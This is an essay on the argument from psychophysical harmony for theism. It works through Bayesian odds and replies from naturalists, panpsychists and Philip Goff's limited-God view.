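Suppose you touch a hot pan. The damage puts your brain in a state, X, that makes you pull your hand away and avoid hot pans in future. X also comes with pain, which is bad and gives you a reason to do exactly that. But the psychophysical laws could have paired X with pleasure, and paired the brain state that actually comes with pleasure with pain. Given closure, everyone would still behave as they do now, so we would flee from pleasure and happily inflict pain on the people we love.

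Evolution explains part of this. Animals with a state that makes them avoid damage leave more offspring, so it is no surprise that we have one. But selection works on animals, not on laws of nature, so it cannot explain why a law pairs that state with pain. To explain why injuries hurt, evolutionary biologists must assume that pain already goes with avoidance. In *Reply to My Friendly Critics*, Hasker argues similarly that selection can favour accurate minds only if mind and body are already suitably matched.

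Perception and speech show the same kind of fit. The brain state that makes you cup your hands to catch a ball comes with an experience of something round, though the laws could have paired it with an experience of a triangle or of random static. When you report that one colour looks more like a second colour than a third, your report is usually true. Cutter and Crummett accept that words might mean different things under different laws. In a world where tomatoes looked green, "reddish" could mean what we call greenish, and people's reports would still be true. But if the laws made everyone experience the same buzzing noise all the time, their reports of similarities between colours would be false.

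A common cause in the brain does not explain this. In the paper's example, a machine prints words and makes sounds. If it always makes a crunching noise just before printing "HIGH", some internal mechanism probably produces both, and nothing more seems to need explaining. If it always makes a high-pitched noise just before printing "HIGH" and a loud one just before "LOUD", we want to know why the words suit the sounds.

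### Which number carries the argument?

Cutter and Crummett compare theism with ordinary naturalistic atheism, on which the universe has no purpose. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence changes the odds as follows:

**new odds of theism = old odds × (probability of harmony on theism ÷ probability of harmony on atheism)**

They suppose that theism starts out one-tenth as likely as atheism, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't. Since 1/10 × 50 = 5, the evidence of harmony would make theism five times as likely as atheism. They consider 50 a very conservative figure.

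Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. Suppose the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega". The chance of finding those exact words might be less than one in 10,000 even if there is a God, but it would still be far greater than the chance if there isn't. Theists therefore don't have to show that God would probably create harmony.

The ratio depends mainly on how improbable harmony is without God. Cutter and Crummett think it is very improbable because most conceivable laws would produce mismatches, and so would the simplest ones, such as a law that pairs every physical state with the experience of the same buzzing noise. But they set aside type-A materialism, which defines pain as the sort of state that makes us avoid things and so makes a mismatch inconceivable. A reader who gives such a view even a small chance of being true gets a very different result.

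Suppose the original ratio of 50 comes from a probability of harmony of 0.5 on theism and 0.01 on atheism. Suppose also that, with or without God, there is a 10 per cent chance that some view of this sort guarantees harmony. The probability of harmony is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on theism and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 on atheism. The table compares this case with three others.

| Assumption | Old odds of theism | Ratio | New odds of theism |
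|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' example | 1 to 10 | 50 | 5 to 1 |
| 10 per cent chance that harmony is guaranteed | 1 to 10 | about 5 | about 1 to 2 |
| Theism is much less likely at the start | 1 to 10,000 | 50 | 1 to 200 |
| Harmony is no likelier with God than without | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |

Ten per cent is a plausible figure, since about one in six philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey called zombies inconceivable. At that figure, harmony still raises the odds of theism, but only about fivefold, however improbable harmony is on all the other views.

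### Is this only a problem for dualists?

Cutter and Crummett argue that dropping dualism or closure does not remove the puzzle. If experiences affect the brain, as interactionists hold, the laws might still have made pleasure cause avoidance. Russellian monists usually accept that different inner natures could have filled the roles physicists describe. Those natures might have given everyone dull grey experiences, or none at all. Cutter and Crummett quote the philosopher Adam Pautz, who asks why we won the "experiential lottery".

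Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is about as surprising for a materialist as for a dualist. Type-B materialists can answer that pain simply is the state that makes us avoid things, so the match between pain and avoidance isn't luck. Cutter and Crummett reply that materialism in general says only that pain is some physical or functional state. Before anyone investigated, pain could have turned out to be any of many such states, and most of them would have been mismatches.

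They compare this with finding huge boulders on an island standing in a neat circle, like Stonehenge, when you had been fairly sure that nobody could move them. You should conclude that people have been there and that the boulders can be moved. Likewise, if pain is identical to a physical state, God could not have chosen which one, because identities are necessary. They therefore think harmony supports theism and dualism together, even for someone who began as a materialist.

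This reasoning applies to materialists who think reason alone leaves open whether pain attracts or repels us. But a type-B materialist could say that we discover by experiment which brain state is pain, while knowing in advance that pain is something we try to avoid. Most of the mismatched identities would then be ruled out from the start, and harmony would be much less surprising.

A multiverse doesn't help either, according to Cutter and Crummett. Some people explain why our universe allows life by supposing that there are many universes and that observers can exist only in hospitable ones. But creatures whose pleasures and pains were the wrong way round could still be observers, so a multiverse does not explain why we are not like that.

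### Three replies from naturalists

One reply is that pain is bad only because of what it does. Montesinos, Lawal and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, suggest that if creatures sought out pain and said they enjoyed it, pain would not be bad for them, so there would be no mismatch. Cutter and Crummett ask us to imagine a disembodied mind that feels exactly what a torture victim feels. Its experience still seems terrible even though it causes no behaviour.

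Montesinos replies that if introspection can show that pain is bad whatever it does, it can equally show that pain must come with an urge to avoid it, which would make the inverted world inconceivable. If introspection can't show this, pain's badness may depend on what pain does. He gives the example of pain asymbolia, a condition in which people say they feel pain but show no distress and do not try to avoid it. He thinks we must say either that they are not in pain or that their pain isn't bad.

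The example is weaker than the dilemma, because people with asymbolia may have the sensation without its unpleasantness, and Cutter and Crummett can say that the badness lies in the unpleasantness. The bodiless sufferer also remains a hard case for anyone who thinks that behaviour makes pain bad. Still, it is plausible that pain by its nature includes an urge to avoid it, and other philosophers have developed this suggestion into a theory.

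On Mørch's phenomenal powers view, conscious states cause their effects because of how they feel. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch starts from the fact that pain goes with harmful things such as burning and suffocation, and pleasure with beneficial ones such as eating. If pain could not have made us pursue it, this pairing is not a coincidence.

Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, finds it perfectly conceivable that pain could make a creature pursue it. He agrees that the idea sounds absurd, but thinks this is because the creature would be deeply irrational. As evidence, he notes that it does not seem absurd to imagine someone whose colour experiences are swapped, although colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains. Mørch could answer that seeing red, unlike being in pain, gives us no urge to do anything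 in particular.

Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain without *trying* to avoid it. But trying is a mental event, and it needs a further link to bodily movement. They can conceive of a pain that makes particles in the brain swerve in useless directions, or that puts out a candle on the other side of the world. Chalmers's panpsychist has a possible answer, since on that view experiences play the physical roles. The trying and the nerve signals could be one process, which we know from the inside and scientists describe from the outside. No further link would then be needed, but this works only if the experiences of particles make up a person's effort. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* also argues that Mørch's account needs a self with causal powers of its own, which would bring back the question of what that self is.

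The remaining reply is that theism does not clearly predict harmony. Pautz asks why we should not believe in a cheese-loving God, given all the cheese on earth, or a suffering-loving God, given all the suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a God who knows everything would know what is worth having and would have reason to create it, whereas a love of cheese would be an arbitrary addition. This is a fair answer about cheese, but suffering is harder to deal with. If God's concern for what is good makes harmony likely, it also makes vast amounts of pointless pain unlikely, so anyone who counts harmony as evidence for God should count such pain as evidence against. Cutter and Crummett accept this, but think the evidence from harmony may outweigh the evidence from suffering even if there is only a small chance that God has a good reason for permitting suffering.

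Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, adds that if only living things are conscious, harmonious experiences (those that fit what their subjects do) are extremely rare in the universe, which is odd if a designer wanted them. He thinks panpsychism makes harmony less puzzling without a designer. If rocks, stars and particles have experiences too, and most of these lack harmony, ours is a lucky exception among many cases, just as one person's lottery win is less striking if many people bought tickets.

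A critic can reply that other people's lottery tickets do not make your win any likelier. Saad answers that we know how lotteries work, but have no comparable knowledge of how we came to observe harmonious experiences rather than others. His proposal also requires panpsychists to believe in a huge number of disordered minds, and he admits he has not shown how confident anyone should be in panpsychism.

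Even if the argument works, it is not evidence for God alone. Cutter and Crummett say it may equally support a limited creator, or Nagel's view that the universe itself tends towards what has value. Montesinos and colleagues think almost all naturalists should prefer views like Nagel's, or type-A materialism, to theism, because these require less change in what naturalists already believe.

### Must panpsychists explain the universe?

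The theologian Joanna Leidenhag, herself a panpsychist, argues in *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism* (2021) that panpsychists' own reasoning supports belief in a creator. Panpsychists such as Strawson reject the idea that experience could just appear when unfeeling matter reaches a certain complexity. She thinks they must be assuming either that everything has a sufficient reason or that every contingent thing, meaning one that might not have existed, has a cause. Traditional arguments for a creator also use these principles. The universe might not have existed, so on either principle it too needs a reason or a cause.

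Panpsychists could reply that the universe exists necessarily. Leidenhag argues that this would make everything that follows from it necessary too. It would also damage the zombie argument. We can conceive of there being no universe, so if the universe is necessary, conceivability is a poor guide to possibility.

Buckareff replies that even if the universe had a creator, that creator need not be the God of theism. If panpsychists insist that effects resemble their causes, the creator of a spatial universe shouldn't be a purely mental being outside space. He also thinks that all explanations stop somewhere, and that naturalists can stop with the universe as theists stop with God. He points out that theists, not naturalists, say the universe came from nothing.

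Buckareff has the stronger argument, because a panpsychist can reject unexplained emergence without accepting either of Leidenhag's principles. Strawson objects to one thing arising from another when nothing about the source accounts for what arises. That objection does not apply to the universe if the universe did not arise from anything. Someone can consistently accept an unexplained starting point and still expect whatever develops from it to be intelligible. Leidenhag's argument does apply to panpsychists who hold that every fact has an explanation, but panpsychism does not require that view, and Chalmers's zombie argument does not use it.

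Leidenhag also thinks panpsychism makes it easier to understand how God acts in the world, because God could influence creatures through their experiences. In her view, this could include comforting people, healing broken legs and moving water molecules to open a path through the Red Sea. She expects no scientist to find a gap in the physical causes. This may work for comfort, but parting the sea would require molecules to move in ways the ordinary laws don't predict. If panpsychists accept causal closure, giving matter an inner nature does not allow for such events.

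### Universes and particles with aims

Goff proposed in 2019 that the universe is an agent, a view that Buckareff calls agential cosmopsychism. Cosmopsychism holds that the universe is conscious, and Goff adds that it recognises what is valuable and acts accordingly. He uses this to explain fine-tuning, the fact that the constants of physics fall in the narrow range that allows life. On this theory, the universe set those constants in its first moments so that life could eventually develop. Buckareff thinks the theory is simpler than either a multiverse or a God outside the universe and explains at least as much, and that it is arguably a form of pantheism, which identifies God with the universe.

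Goff has also suggested that matter responds to reasons, a view he calls pan-agentialism. A particle would act on very simple inclinations, as an animal acts on its hunger. Its inclinations would be so limited that it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, which physicists would describe as obeying a law. More complex creatures would have richer experiences and more options. The theory would explain harmony, because pain would go with avoidance if things tend by nature to do what their experiences give them reason to do.

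Saad has proposed a related law for dualists, on which an experience causes, within certain limits, whatever physical response is most appropriate to it. He has since pointed out a weakness in it: countless other laws were possible. We can therefore ask why this one holds, just as we could ask why pain goes with avoidance. He also notes that the basic laws we know do not seem to involve reasons or aims.

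Pan-agentialism also has a problem with physics. If particles in a brain respond to reasons in ways the known laws do not predict, experimenters should be able to detect the difference, and Carroll's case against new influences applies. If the particles always follow the known laws, then their movements always fit both the laws and the reasons, and that agreement needs explaining as much as harmony did.

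### Goff's changing view of God

In *Galileo's Error* (2019), Goff presented panpsychism as an alternative to theism, which was one of Leidenhag's complaints. His book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) includes a chapter called "Cosmic Purpose Without God", according to the Blog of the APA's *Philip Goff's Pan-Optimism* (2025). The theologian Keith Ward observed in a *Book review* (2024) that Goff was not writing from a religious point of view, though he was clearly sympathetic to some Christian accounts. But the book also discusses a limited designer, and Woolfe's *A Response to Philip Goff's 'Limited God Hypothesis'* (2024) describes it as making a case for one.

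By 2024 Goff was arguing directly for a good God of limited power. In *A God of Limited Power*, he says that traditional theists cannot explain suffering and atheists cannot explain fine-tuning, whereas such a God would account for both. He suggests that God could perhaps create complex life only by starting with something simple and letting it evolve, with all the pain that involves. He also thinks Christianity makes more sense on this view, because a timeless, immaterial God might have had to enter human life to share eternal life with us. He calls an afterlife a reasonable hope, because nobody knows whether God is powerful enough to provide one. In *Review of Philip Goff*, Mckee (2025) reports that Goff now describes his position as a heretical form of Christianity.

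The main change in Goff's view is that he now believes in a good but limited God, whereas before he argued for purpose without a traditional God and treated a limited designer as one possibility. Goff rejects the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning, which he used to accept. If you met a monkey typing perfect English, he says, learning that countless other monkeys on distant planets were typing nonsense would not explain it. The same reasoning would count against Saad's use of many disordered minds to make our harmony less surprising.

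The limited God fits the evidence better than an all-powerful one, but partly because Goff can choose the limits to suit the evidence. Cutter and Crummett describe an extreme case, a God whose favourite arrangement of stars is exactly the one we see. That hypothesis predicts the night sky perfectly, but it is so specific that it was very improbable to begin with. Goff's hypothesis is far less contrived, though the claim that God can make physical laws but not make people directly still needs some independent support.

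Whether basic purposes count as natural depends on the test. A law that favours valuable outcomes could be as regular as any other, so it passes Chalmers's test, and Nagel places such tendencies within nature. Maitzen's test excludes basic purposes, and Cutter and Crummett also treat them as a departure from naturalism. A law that favours certain outcomes is very different, though, from an agent that knows the options and chooses the best. Goff's conscious universe is much like a god, although it is within nature. His timeless, immaterial creator is outside nature and would count as supernatural on almost any definition.

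Panpsychism did not require Goff to make this change. His case for a limited God rests on fine-tuning and suffering, and a materialist about human minds could make the same argument.
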